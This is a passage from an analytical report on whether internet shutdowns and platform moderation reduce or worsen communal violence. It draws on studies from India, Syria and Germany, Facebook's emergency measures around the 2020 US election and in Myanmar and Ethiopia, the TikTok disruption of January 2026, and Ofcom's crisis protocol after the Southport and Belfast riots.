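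The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where Schutte works, went further than the study when it announced both that hateful posts had preceded violence and that the absence of internet access "effectively halted this cycle". Most of the Ram posts were not hate speech, and Schutte and his colleagues write that their data cannot prove cause and effect.

More importantly, the link between posts and attacks can disappear without any fall in attacks. Imagine a state where Ram hashtags are rare on half of all days and common on the other half, with one attack on each rare day and three on each common day. During an outage, it has two attacks every day. The hashtags no longer predict attacks, but the average is still two a day. An outage would also cut people off from the Kabir posts, which may have been preventing some attacks.

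The Koo study also does not test the kind of shutdown that matters most here. Schutte and colleagues sensibly left out shutdowns that officials had ordered because of communal tension, since including them would have brought back the selection problem.

### When the government is doing the killing

These researchers all treat the government as trying to restore order, or at least to stop a protest. In Syria, the government was responsible for much of the violence. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared internet blackouts with daily records of people killed by government forces. The data ran from March 2011 to September 2013, according to Informed Comment (2015). Government killings rose significantly around blackouts, especially where the army was fighting armed opponents.

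Gohdes argues that the army cut the network to stop its opponents from coordinating while it attacked them. If so, the blackout and the killing were parts of one operation, as they may have been in Iran. Keeping the internet on might then have helped the opponents defend themselves without stopping the attack.

She also tested whether the government was using blackouts to hide atrocities, which meant estimating how many deaths nobody had recorded. Researchers can do this by comparing lists. Suppose one group records 100 deaths, another records 80, and 40 names appear on both lists. The first group recorded half of the deaths on the second list, so it probably recorded about half of all deaths, which puts the total at around 200. The two groups recorded 140 different deaths, so about 60 went unrecorded. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a death more likely to be on the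 other, which is doubtful when both groups rely on the same witnesses.

Gohdes found no sign that the share of killings that went undocumented grew during blackouts, as it should have if blackouts hid killings. This doesn't show what Iran's government intended in January 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that every blackout during a massacre is meant to conceal it. The tactical explanation may also be incomplete, since Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports that victims during Syrian blackouts were more likely to be civilians than victims at other times.

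### Does being cut off make people angry?

One common explanation for why shutdowns might backfire is that people resent them. Nepal's 2025 ban clearly had that effect. The evidence from India is weaker. Schiller found that fewer than 0.5% of descriptions of protests around the time of a shutdown mentioned it, though resentment might bring people out to protest even when it isn't the stated cause.

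Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis tested people's reactions more directly in *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*. In August 2024, they paid 246 villagers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh 1,000 rupees each, about $12, to go without the internet for 48 hours. Surveyors set a limit on each phone that stopped almost all data. The researchers expected the inconvenience to make people more critical of shutdowns, but support rose slightly, by too little to be statistically significant. Participants talked about spending time with their families and doing other things offline.

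The volunteers were unusual, since only about one in ten people approached agreed to take part and the researchers excluded anyone who needed the internet for work during those two days. Participants also knew when their connection would return, and there was no unrest nearby. The experiment therefore shows that a short interruption during a calm period does not necessarily turn people against shutdowns. It provides little evidence about how a shopkeeper who cannot take payments, or a mother who cannot reach her son during a riot, would feel.

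The result helps explain why shutdowns remain politically easy. A national survey that Garimella and colleagues cite found that 56% of Indians supported them.

Time offline does not necessarily make people friendlier to other groups, either. Schutte and colleagues describe an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which some people stopped using Facebook while the country was commemorating genocide. They ended up with more negative views of other ethnic groups than people who kept using it. The result does not seem to hold in every country.

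### Do the findings contradict each other?

The researchers were often counting different things.

| What they counted | Where | What happened when people lost the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Myanmar | Fell in the first shutdown, with no detectable effect in later ones (Fertig) |
| Protests | India | More the next day (Belenkov and Sedashov), or no detectable effect (Schiller) |
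| Riots | India | More than in similar places that kept a signal (Schiller) |
| Attacks on refugees | Germany | Fell (Müller and Schwarz) |
| Attacks on religious minorities | India | No longer followed the pattern of hashtags (Schutte and colleagues) |
| Killings by the government | Syria | Rose (Gohdes) |

Several of these results could be true together. A demonstration depends on thousands of people knowing when and where to meet. A riot can start among people who are already in the street, and it may get worse if organisers can't reach their stewards. An arson attack on a refugee hostel takes only a few people, who may not need help planning it but may be motivated by what they have been reading all week. A shutdown could therefore shrink marches and discourage a few arsonists while making an existing crowd more dangerous.

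That does not explain everything, because the two results on Indian protests still disagree. Schiller's deserves more weight because he compared places that officials had treated alike. Riots in India are also often attacks on minorities, so the two are hard to separate. If losing the internet reduced such attacks in India as strongly as it seems to have done in Germany, Schiller should have found fewer riots, but he found more.

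Part of the answer may be that a technical failure differs from a shutdown. When Facebook crashes, people can still phone each other, read the news and look up whether a road is safe. The crash also doesn't come with an emergency announcement or the arrival of soldiers. The German results therefore support interrupting a hostile feed much more strongly than they support cutting off a city's communications.

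On present evidence, a government has no good reason to expect a general shutdown to reduce riots, and some reason to fear it will make them worse. It has better reason to expect fewer demonstrations, at least the first time it imposes a shutdown. It is less settled whether a brief, narrow interruption could prevent attacks on a minority, and the German study is a serious reason to think it might.

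### What would a decisive study need?

A randomised trial would answer much of this, but no official will decide at random whether to cut off a town that may be about to riot. Randomising the end of a shutdown would be easier to defend. Once a state government had decided to reconnect twenty districts, it could pick ten at random and reconnect them a day early. If the shutdown had been reducing violence, those ten should see more of it that day than the other ten. Nobody would lose a connection for the sake of research. But such a trial would provide little evidence about the first hours of a riot, when a shutdown might matter most.

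Researchers could study those hours by looking at shutdowns that almost happened. Police sometimes request a shutdown and don't get it, or a government prepares one and drops the plan, as France did in October 2026. Comparing these cases with similar ones in which the shutdown went ahead would be fairer than comparing riots with quiet districts. Governments would have to keep and release records of refused requests, along with the reasons.

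Researchers would also need to record injuries, deaths, attendance and who attacked whom, since a count of "riots" gives a broken window the same weight as a massacre. They would need to monitor neighbouring districts too, in case people travelled to where their phones worked.

Even then, researchers would need many cases. Suppose one in ten threatened districts would have a deadly riot within two days without a shutdown, and a shutdown would halve that risk. Researchers would need about 430 districts with a shutdown and 430 similar ones without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 are far too few. One order can cover several districts, but those districts share the same crisis, so they add less information than separate cases.

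Governments already hold much of the data needed to test whether shutdowns reduce violence, including police logs and hospital admissions. But when Rydzak wrote about Sri Lanka's 2019 social media block, he had found no government that had presented evidence that its shutdown protected the public.

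## What happened when platforms turned down inflammatory posts themselves?

A server outage at Facebook cuts users off from every post, but the company can also choose to make only hateful posts less visible. It did this on a large scale around the 2020 American election, the case researchers know most about.

### How an emergency changes the ranking

Facebook normally demotes posts that a classifier rates as probably breaking its rules. In an emergency, it also demotes posts rated less likely to break them. It does this because activity can rise faster than its enforcement systems can handle, according to *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021).

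Suppose moderators can check 1,000 reported posts an hour, and reports jump to 7,000 an hour. After three hours, 18,000 posts are waiting, and moderators will need another 18 hours to reach the last one. Demotion limits how far suspicious posts spread in the meantime.

In Port Ansel, the platform might normally multiply a post's score by 0.2 if the probability of incitement is at least 0.8. For the weekend of the march, it lowers that threshold to 0.4. The rumour and the hospital's correction have the same scores as in the earlier example, and the other figures are also invented.

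| Post | Ordinary score | Probability of incitement | Score with the emergency threshold | Score with a graded cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour about the student | 166 | 0.20 | 166 | 133 |
| Address of the flats, with a time | 120 | 0.65 | 24 | 42 |
| Neighbour's plea not to burn the flats | 90 | 0.45 | 18 | 50 |
| Hospital's correction | 37 | 0.02 | 37 | 36 |

With the ordinary threshold, the platform would demote nothing. The emergency threshold moves the address below the correction. That hardly matters with only four posts, but in a feed with hundreds of candidates, a post that scores 24 instead of 120 may rank too low for anyone to see.

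The neighbour's plea falls even further. The rumour that police beat a student to death stays at the top because it contains no call to attack the police. To demote it, the platform would need a different classifier or a fact-checker's ruling.

A platform can avoid the sudden drop at the threshold by cutting a post's reach more as the probability of a violation rises. Sissons and Isaac write in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that Facebook may demote a post even when that probability is very low, and that the size of the cut depends on the probability and on local conditions. A post with a 25% chance of being hate speech may lose less reach than one with a 50% chance. The table uses the simplest version, which multiplies each post's score by the probability that it is not incitement. The plea now ranks above the address, but both rank above the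 correction, so the rule helps the arsonists as well as the neighbour.

Neither rule removes the address. Demotion just gives a moderator more time to find it, and in Port Ansel the moderator has only until eleven.

Facebook used many other emergency measures, including these:

| Measure | When |
|---|---|
| Stop recommending civic groups for people to join | From before the election, and later permanently |
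| Limit the reach of live videos that probably concerned the election | Around the election |
| Delete probable violations automatically, on weaker evidence and before a moderator had looked | Around the election |
| Freeze comments on some group posts, and stop groups from adopting names that denied the election result | In 2020, then rolled back |
| Require group administrators to approve more posts before they appear | From 6 January 2021 |
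| Switch off comments automatically where hate speech or incitement became frequent in a group | From 6 January 2021 |
| Block new events near the White House, the US Capitol and state capitols | From mid-January until the inauguration |

Some of these measures do not require Facebook to judge what a post means. For example, a group that Facebook stops recommending grows more slowly whatever its members write. But when Facebook requires posts in a group to be approved before they appear, the decision falls to the group's administrator, who may be the person organising the trouble.

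### From the election to the attack on the Capitol

Americans voted on 3 November 2020, and President Trump falsely claimed that he had won. Facebook had prepared for a disputed result. It made 63 temporary changes to its news feed, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). The public still does not know exactly when most of the changes began or what each one did.

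The measures affected a lot of harmless material. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 Facebook memo to staff, called them "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For instance, the limits on live video reduced the audience for some broadcasts unrelated to the election.

Facebook rolled back many of the measures between late November and mid-December. Rosen, then its vice-president for integrity, writes that it did so gradually, as signals such as the number of user reports returned to earlier levels, and that it kept many measures in place until the inauguration on 20 January.

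User reports are a reasonable way to detect a riot that has already started, but they are much less useful for anticipating one. In this case, the date of the next flashpoint was known in advance, because Congress was due to certify the election result on 6 January. Facebook had removed the first large "Stop the Steal" group in November, but similar groups were still active on that day.

On 6 January, Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and reports of incitement on Facebook and Instagram rose to about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* describes the internal documents behind this figure, which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed to the American financial regulator. During the riot, Facebook employees considered restoring old restrictions and adding new ones.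 They called some of the proposals, such as demoting posts that promoted the storming, a "first line of reactive defense".

The same documents describe in unusual detail how employees working under pressure chose which posts to demote. They built automated systems to find two false claims: that left-wing Antifa activists were behind the attack, and that Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home. They excluded posts containing phrases such as "MAGA losers" to avoid catching people who were criticising the rioters. They also let through posts saying that Trump would invoke the Act, because these were predictions, but counted "he signed the Insurrection Act" as misinformation.

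Facebook announced that day, in *Our Response to the Violence in Washington* (Rosen and Bickert, 2021), that it would remove praise for the attack and calls to bring weapons anywhere in the country. It also removed calls for protests, even peaceful ones, that would break Washington's curfew. That went beyond preventing violence, but a crowd had just overrun the legislature. Facebook also removed a video in which Trump addressed the rioters, and the next day it blocked his accounts indefinitely.

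On 11 January, Facebook began removing posts containing the phrase "stop the steal". Rosen and Bickert (2021) say in *Our Preparations Ahead of Inauguration Day* that the company was also promoting accurate information about the election and the attack in place of posts that probably denied the result or portrayed the rioters as victims.

Critics argue that Facebook switched the earlier measures off too soon. Ciaran O'Connor, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, told reporters that keeping them might have prevented some of the extremism of 6 January. Haugen, by contrast, alleged that Facebook demoted posts instead of removing them, even though it knew this was ineffective, because it feared criticism for removing harmless ones by mistake.

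Rosen calls it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one item in a long list of precautions, and says responsibility lies with the rioters and those who incited them. He is right about who was responsible, but the rollback may still have made the attack easier to organise, and people may still ask why Facebook did it.

### Did the measures reduce anything?

The fullest data come from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included Meta employees, studied about a billion posts that American adults shared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021. It looked most closely at posts with at least 100 shares.

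Posts of this kind that fact-checkers rated false were getting around 50 million views a day in July and close to zero just before the election. Daily views jumped the day after the vote, fell again in late November and rose in December, after Facebook had withdrawn many of its measures. The number of widely shared false posts grew about tenfold in early to mid-December.

González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation is the simplest explanation for the decline, since people do not normally lose interest in false political claims as an election approaches. That seems reasonable, but the decline began in July, long before the most intensive measures started around 9 October. Facebook may have made other changes that it never disclosed. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details about the emergency measures but did not get them.

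The jump after election day also happened while the measures were in force. Either they were badly suited to the new falsehoods or enforcement could not keep up. Facebook sharply reduced the reach of pages and groups that repeatedly posted false claims but was less strict with individual users. That left a clear gap, because users started 89% of the widely shared false posts.

Bagchi and colleagues studied news outlets instead of individual claims. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. For example, a share of 10 in every 100 views would have fallen to between seven and eight. They note that false election news may have been surging at the time. If so, the changes had a larger effect than a 24% reduction.

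This would explain why their measure stayed low while González-Bailón and colleagues saw false posts rebound in December. Most posts by ordinary users contain no link to a news site, so a change that favours reliable outlets barely affects them. González-Bailón and colleagues also cite less favourable evidence from Bandy and Diakopoulos, who found that a measure meant to make credible sources more visible had minimal effects.

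Bagchi and colleagues published their analysis as a letter in *Science* because the emergency overlapped with a well-known experiment in the same journal. In that experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook users a newest-first feed and found that the usual algorithmic feed showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content. For much of the experiment, the algorithmic feed was the emergency version, so the result doesn't establish that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, though readers could easily conclude that it does.

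Guess and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, replied in the journal. Beckwith (2024) reports in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* that they accepted that the algorithm had changed during the experiment and that this might limit how far the results apply elsewhere. They maintained that the study was a valid comparison with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. Both sides can be right, but citing the experiment as evidence about an ordinary week is a misuse of it.

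All of this concerns what people saw, and it is much less clear whether it changed what they did. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut content from untrustworthy sources in volunteers' feeds by about 70% for several months. They found no measurable effect on the many outcomes they had chosen in advance, even among people who had been seeing a lot of such content.

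That result suggests platforms should not expect demotion to change beliefs quickly, but it is weaker evidence about riots. Only a tiny fraction of Facebook users would ever storm a building, so a change in their behaviour would not show up in an average. The experiment also changed only the volunteers' feeds, while an emergency measure would change those of their friends and the people organising the buses too.

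### Too little, in too few languages

Critics accuse Facebook of doing almost nothing in Myanmar until it was too late. In 2017, the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country and killed thousands. In *Meta's new content policies risk fueling more mass violence and genocide*, de Brún and Sawyeddollah write that local groups had warned the company repeatedly since 2013 that people were using Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Sawyeddollah survived the attacks. De Brún works for Amnesty International, which found that Facebook's ranking systems had amplified the hatred and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities.

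Facebook was poorly equipped to respond. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, and the company later admitted it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. An emergency threshold is useless without a classifier that works in the local language and moderators who can check the results.

By the time war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, Facebook had made more preparations. In *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, Ndegwa and Smith report that the company had put the country in its highest risk category two years before their 2021 update. Moderators could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. But the software that looked for hate speech before anyone reported it covered only Amharic and Oromo, not Tigrinya, the main language of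 Tigray.

Ndegwa and Smith also report that Facebook acted against more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, about 98% of them before a user complained. The 98% is a share of the posts Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how much hate speech Facebook missed. If software found 98 hateful posts, users reported two and another 900 went unnoticed, the figure would still be 98%.

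When a platform fails to catch a dangerous post, the consequences can be very direct. In autumn 2021, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and made false accusations against him. Gunmen shot him outside his home that November. His son Abrham says that he reported the posts and that Facebook did not act until after his father's death. He is suing Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya, where a court ruled in 2025 that it could hear the case. The court has not yet decided whether Meta was at fault, but the accusation resembles the problem of the address in Port Ansel. Meta needed to take down a few posts quickly, and calming the whole country would not have been a substitute.

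In Ethiopia, Facebook reduced the reach of posts that had already passed through a chain of two or more people. This does not depend on a post's language, so it slows a rumour in Tigrinya as much as one in English. It also slows a true warning about a militia on the road if villagers are passing it from friend to friend.

Sissons and Isaac write that Meta reassesses every six months which countries are most at risk, and that it hired moderators in 12 more languages in a single year. This preparation matters more than a clever emergency measure, because a platform can't recruit and train Tigrinya speakers in the first hours of a massacre.

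### Rules for the next crisis

After 6 January, the Oversight Board told Meta to write down how it would act in a crisis. Meta created and funds the board, and the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta responded in 2022 with its Crisis Policy Protocol, which sets out how the company decides that a crisis has begun and which temporary policies it can then use. The protocol makes Meta less likely to improvise, but somebody at the company still has to decide when to activate it.

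Meta introduced a separate protocol for politicians, celebrities and other prominent people as it prepared to let Trump back in early 2023. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), a public figure who breaks its rules by inciting or celebrating ongoing violence can lose the ability to post for one month to two years. Meta considers the person's record, their influence over those involved and how serious the violence is. Before the restriction ends, it consults experts on whether the danger has passed, and it can extend the restriction if it hasn't.

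The protocol also covers posts that break no rule. If a returning public figure keeps posting the kind of material that led to the suspension, Meta can leave it on their page but keep it out of everyone's feed, including their followers' feeds. For a candidate during an election, that is a severe penalty for lawful speech. In July 2024, four months before the presidential election, Meta said it would periodically review whether the heavier penalties were still appropriate, so that users could hear from candidates.

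In April 2025, the Oversight Board reviewed Meta's crisis rules in its decisions on three Facebook posts from the previous summer's riots in Britain. One post called for attacks on mosques and on buildings where migrants lived. Another showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and gave a time and place to gather. The third showed Muslim men chasing a crying toddler. Meta had left all three up. After the board took up the case, Meta admitted that leaving up the first post was a mistake, but it defended its decisions on the other two. The board ordered Meta to remove all three.

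The board also criticised Meta for being slow. Rioting began on 30 July 2024, but Meta did not designate Britain a high-risk location, a status that allows stricter removals, until 6 August. The riots lasted only about a week, so by then the designation could do very little. Critics had made much the same complaint about Meta's response in Ethiopia, but the British posts were in English and Britain is one of Meta's richest markets, so language alone cannot explain the delay.

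On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its rules on hateful speech, end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use automated enforcement mainly for the most serious violations. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company was also getting rid of most demotions based on a prediction that a post might break the rules, and would require more confidence in the prediction for the rest.

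That reverses the logic of the emergency measures, at least on ordinary days. In Port Ansel, it would be like raising the normal threshold from 0.8 to 0.95. Meta can still lower the threshold when a crisis begins, but it would have to lower it further, and somebody would have to notice the crisis in time. Now that Meta has ended its American fact-checking program, it is also harder to repeat the research by González-Bailón and colleagues, who relied on fact-checkers' ratings to identify false posts.

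De Brún and Sawyeddollah warn that the changes raise the risk of mass violence, although they accept that Meta has often wrongly restricted legitimate posts. The Oversight Board complained that Meta announced the changes hastily and did not say publicly whether it had examined their effect on human rights.

### TikTok, January 2026

On 22 January 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business. A leading investor was Oracle, the software company of Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, some videos were getting no views, and users were accusing the app of hiding videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had just shot dead in Minneapolis.

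Some users also could not send private messages containing "Epstein", the name of the late sex offender whose connection to Trump had become a political problem. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that the block was inconsistent, and that TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was looking into the cause. TikTok told users in the app that it had blocked their messages "to protect our community", a notice that a server failure would not normally produce.

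TikTok blamed the wider problems on a power cut at a data centre, according to Axios' *How TikTok became a flashpoint in the ICE firestorm* (2026). Oracle said bad weather had caused the power cut. The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) notes that the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed criticism of Trump, but did not explain how it had confirmed them. Newsom asked the state's justice department to determine whether TikTok had broken the law. California does not appear to have published any findings.

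Eight academics published their findings in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They compared public videos that mentioned immigration enforcement, Pretti, Trump or Epstein with videos about recipes and the Oscars. If TikTok had been hiding political videos, recipe videos should have continued as normal. Instead, new posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the reported power cut, and mentions of Pretti and the raids recovered about 24 hours later. Views of both political and non-political videos also plunged, then began to recover.

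This is good evidence that a real fault explains most of what users saw, but it does not rule out a smaller act of censorship at the same time. The academics could not see private messages, and TikTok might have demoted a few posts without affecting the totals. It might even have hidden criticism of the raids and promoted praise for them without changing the totals, since both contain the same keywords. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, told the American public broadcaster NPR that outsiders cannot verify what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm.

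More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, checked 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour in April 2026. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate piece of evidence, they found a fairly small difference in reach between opposing political sides. By that calculation, if the two sides had the same reach, chance would produce a gap at least that big less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. But 99 readings of the same video are not 99 independent pieces of evidence. When they shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real difference could exist, the same method still reported a significant difference 95% of the time.

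When they compared whole accounts instead, they found no significant difference, but with so few accounts they could rule out only large gaps. They might well have missed a gap in which a random account from one side outperformed a random account from the other 70% of the time. Immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the January complaints, had only 11 usable accounts, too few to support any conclusion.

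Researchers can also set up fake accounts and record what TikTok recommends to them. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this in 323 experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Fake accounts can reveal a lopsided feed but not why the app recommended those videos, and researchers have to be running them before a crisis starts.

Suppose a video of a raid would normally get 10,000 views and gets 400. The person who posted it sees only the view count. If TikTok demoted the video, the company's logs should contain the penalty and the time it took effect. If a server failed, they should contain unanswered requests. If people were tired of the subject, the logs should show that the app offered them the video and they scrolled past.

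## What happened when governments asked platforms to change what users saw?

Logs like these would show what TikTok did to the video, but not necessarily whether an official had asked it to. Officials often make such requests by email, in a meeting or through an "advisory", and the people whose posts lose their audience seldom hear about them. Britain and India both made such requests during recent unrest. Outsiders know more about these than usual because journalists and foreign politicians revealed what the officials had kept private.

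### Southport, 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, widely viewed posts claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and gave him an invented name. The next evening, a crowd attacked the town's mosque and the police guarding it. Riots followed in other towns and cities, and in Rotherham rioters tried to set fire to a hotel housing asylum seekers.

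Police had said on the first day that the suspect was born in Cardiff. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name him, which should have ended the rumour for anyone following the news. The attack on the Rotherham hotel came three days later. Some rioters probably never cared whether the rumour was true, because they were angry about immigration in general. An earlier or more prominent correction might have kept some people at home, but it could not have removed that anger.

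Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act the year before, but its duty on platforms to deal with illegal posts had not yet taken effect, so officials could only ask them to act. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, met TikTok, Meta, Google and X and pressed them to act on misinformation and incitement. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publicly told platforms that they did not have to wait for the duty to take effect. X was an awkward company to ask because its owner, Elon Musk, was posting that civil war in Britain was inevitable.

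Other requests were private. According to the British broadcaster LBC, citing The Telegraph, the technology department's National Security and Online Information Team complained to platforms about posts critical of mass migration and asylum hotels, and warned that content was "exacerbating tensions". The emails became public a year later because the US House Judiciary Committee had obtained them.

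Some of the posts concerned "two-tier policing", the claim that British police treat white or right-wing crowds more harshly than others. According to GB News' *US Congress namechecks Keir Starmer as it blasts Britain*, the committee accused "British regulators" of trying to censor legitimate criticism of the government, including "narratives" about two-tier justice. These emails came from a unit in a ministry, so they are not evidence against Ofcom. Attenborough (2025), writing for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, adds in *Britain's expanding censorship machine* that the state had used the same unit to monitor lawful dissent during the Covid lockdowns.

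The officials reasonably worried that a post claiming the police protect migrants and beat locals could bring people out to fight the police. But such a post is also a claim about how the state is using force, and the public most needs to argue about that during a riot. One of the riot posts that the Oversight Board later ordered Meta to remove called for attacks on mosques, which is probably a crime. Officials who report a complaint about two-tier policing are instead reporting an opinion about their own side.

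The unit could not order platforms to remove anything, and it is unclear how many posts, if any, they took down because of its emails. However, the companies knew that Ofcom would soon be able to fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, which gave them a reason to cooperate even if nobody threatened them.

Ofcom sent ministers its evaluation on 22 October 2024. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wrote that false claims about the attacker had spread widely, some from accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and that online activity was clearly connected to the disorder. She found that most platforms had acted quickly but that their responses were uneven. This connection doesn't show how much smaller the riots would have been if the platforms had done better, but people did use them to urge attacks on particular buildings, which is reason enough to want a faster response.

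### Ofcom's plan for the next crisis

The Southport riots lasted about a week. Ofcom began work on a crisis plan the day after Dawes sent her letter, according to the request reproduced in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It published the final version, *Crisis response protocol* (2026), on 9 June 2026, more than nineteen months later.

The protocol consists of additions to Ofcom's codes of practice. Companies do not have to follow the codes, but the law treats those that do as meeting the duties the codes cover, so most will find it safer to comply.

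Ofcom defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens the safety of people in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have caused, or resulted from, a significant increase in certain kinds of content on the platform. These are illegal content involving terrorism, hate, harassment, threats or foreign interference, and abusive, hateful or violent content that is harmful to children. A riot in one town can qualify, and so can an event abroad if it endangers people in the UK.

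Each company decides whether a crisis exists on its own service. It has to choose its warning signs in advance, such as a jump in user complaints, news reports or information from the police, and say how it will monitor them. Ofcom set no number for a "significant increase", because 500 threats a day might be normal on one platform and alarming on another.

When a company decides that a crisis has begun or is likely, it should deploy a team with enough senior people to make quick decisions. The company might move moderators from other work, write new guidance for them or search for keywords connected with the violence. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them. The company should review what it did and record its key decisions once the crisis is over or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

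Neither Ofcom nor the government can declare a crisis under the protocol, but a minister can put pressure on companies through Ofcom. Section 175 of the Online Safety Act allows the Secretary of State to give Ofcom a direction if he or she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to public health, public safety or national security. The direction may require Ofcom to issue a public statement notice, which obliges a company to publish, by a set date, what it is doing about the threat. Under the protocol, a company should consider such a notice when deciding whether it faces a crisis, but it can still decide that it doesn't.

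This pressure is more open than the emails of 2024 because the company has to answer in public, but it could still encourage excessive removals. A company that must explain itself within a day would probably rather announce that it removed 40,000 posts than that it investigated and removed 300.

In Port Ansel, a platform following the protocol would look for the post that gives the address of the flats, because it threatens violence. The protocol usually wouldn't cover the false rumour about the student or demands for the mayor to resign. Ofcom declined to include misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children under the Act, because its codes can only help companies meet duties Parliament has given them.

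The same limit would have applied to most posts about the Southport attacker. People who repeated the rumour generally believed it, and passing on a false story in good faith is not normally a crime in Britain. So although the riots that led Ofcom to write the protocol could have activated it, the protocol would not have covered most posts spreading the rumour that helped start them.

Limiting removals to illegal posts does not prevent mistakes either. Ofcom accepts that some companies may put speed before accuracy and remove lawful posts, possibly including journalism and political speech. It does not recommend this, but it thinks a higher risk of such errors is likely to be proportionate in a rare emergency. Suppose a platform normally removes 900 illegal posts and 100 lawful ones in a day. In a crisis it loosens its rules for removal and takes down 1,400 illegal posts and 600 lawful ones,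 which is 500 more of each. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on what the posts were. Removing one more post that gives a target's address might justify deleting many jokes by mistake, but perhaps not deleting the only film of a police shooting.

The public may never learn what was agreed. Companies do not have to publish their reviews or send them to Ofcom, although Ofcom can ask for them. Ofcom suggests that they might also record their dealings with outside bodies, including government, but does not require it. If a police officer used the dedicated channel to complain about posts accusing the police of brutality, the company could act on the complaint without the public finding out.

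Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation thought the plan was too weak. Demos, a think tank, wanted companies to respond within eight hours, citing research that found harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis. Ofcom instead asks them to act "as soon as reasonably practicable". The Online Safety Act Network objected to letting companies choose their own warning signs. Several organisations wanted the protocol to cover misinformation.

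Others thought the protocol too strong. The Together Campaign and several individuals feared it would let Ofcom or the government declare a crisis and use emergency powers against lawful speech. Ofcom replied, correctly, that the protocol creates no such powers, but this does not address the worry that companies will try to guess what ministers want.

A large service would spend about £14,000 to £47,000 in total, based on Ofcom's estimates, to write the plan, train a team, open the police channel and review one crisis. Cost is therefore not a serious objection for the biggest platforms.

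### Belfast, June 2026

Rioting broke out in Belfast on the day Ofcom published the protocol. A serious knife attack in the city on the night of Monday 8 June led to violence that included racist attacks, arson against homes and vehicles, and attacks on the police. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026), dated 10 June, attributes some of the unrest to incitement online.

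In the letter, Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told companies to remove illegal content quickly and to follow any crisis plans they already had. He asked them to start using the new measures without waiting for Parliament. He also recognised the right to peaceful protest. Ofcom contacted individual companies as well where it saw particular risks. Ofcom did not name any posts or accounts for removal, and said its job was to make sure platforms have proper systems.

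By then the duties on illegal content were in force, so Ofcom could punish a company that ignored them, which it could not have done in 2024. When a member of the public asked whether Ofcom held any document that considered enforcement over the Belfast riots, the regulator refused to confirm or deny it in its reply of 15 July, saying that an answer could harm its ability to enforce the law. Secrecy can be reasonable while an investigation is possible, but it also leaves the public unable to tell whether the letter had any effect.

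The new measures were not in force during the riots. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*, confirms that in June they still had to pass through Parliament, and Ofcom did not say when that process would end.

On 1 July, MPs pressed the government to go further, according to Westminster Brief. One MP cited riots in Epsom and Ewell, in the south of England, where false information had over two million views and was still trending on X two days after the police corrected it. The MP asked for one set of mandatory crisis standards for all platforms. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government had asked Ofcom to speed up the crisis measures, and defended putting most effort into the riskiest platforms.

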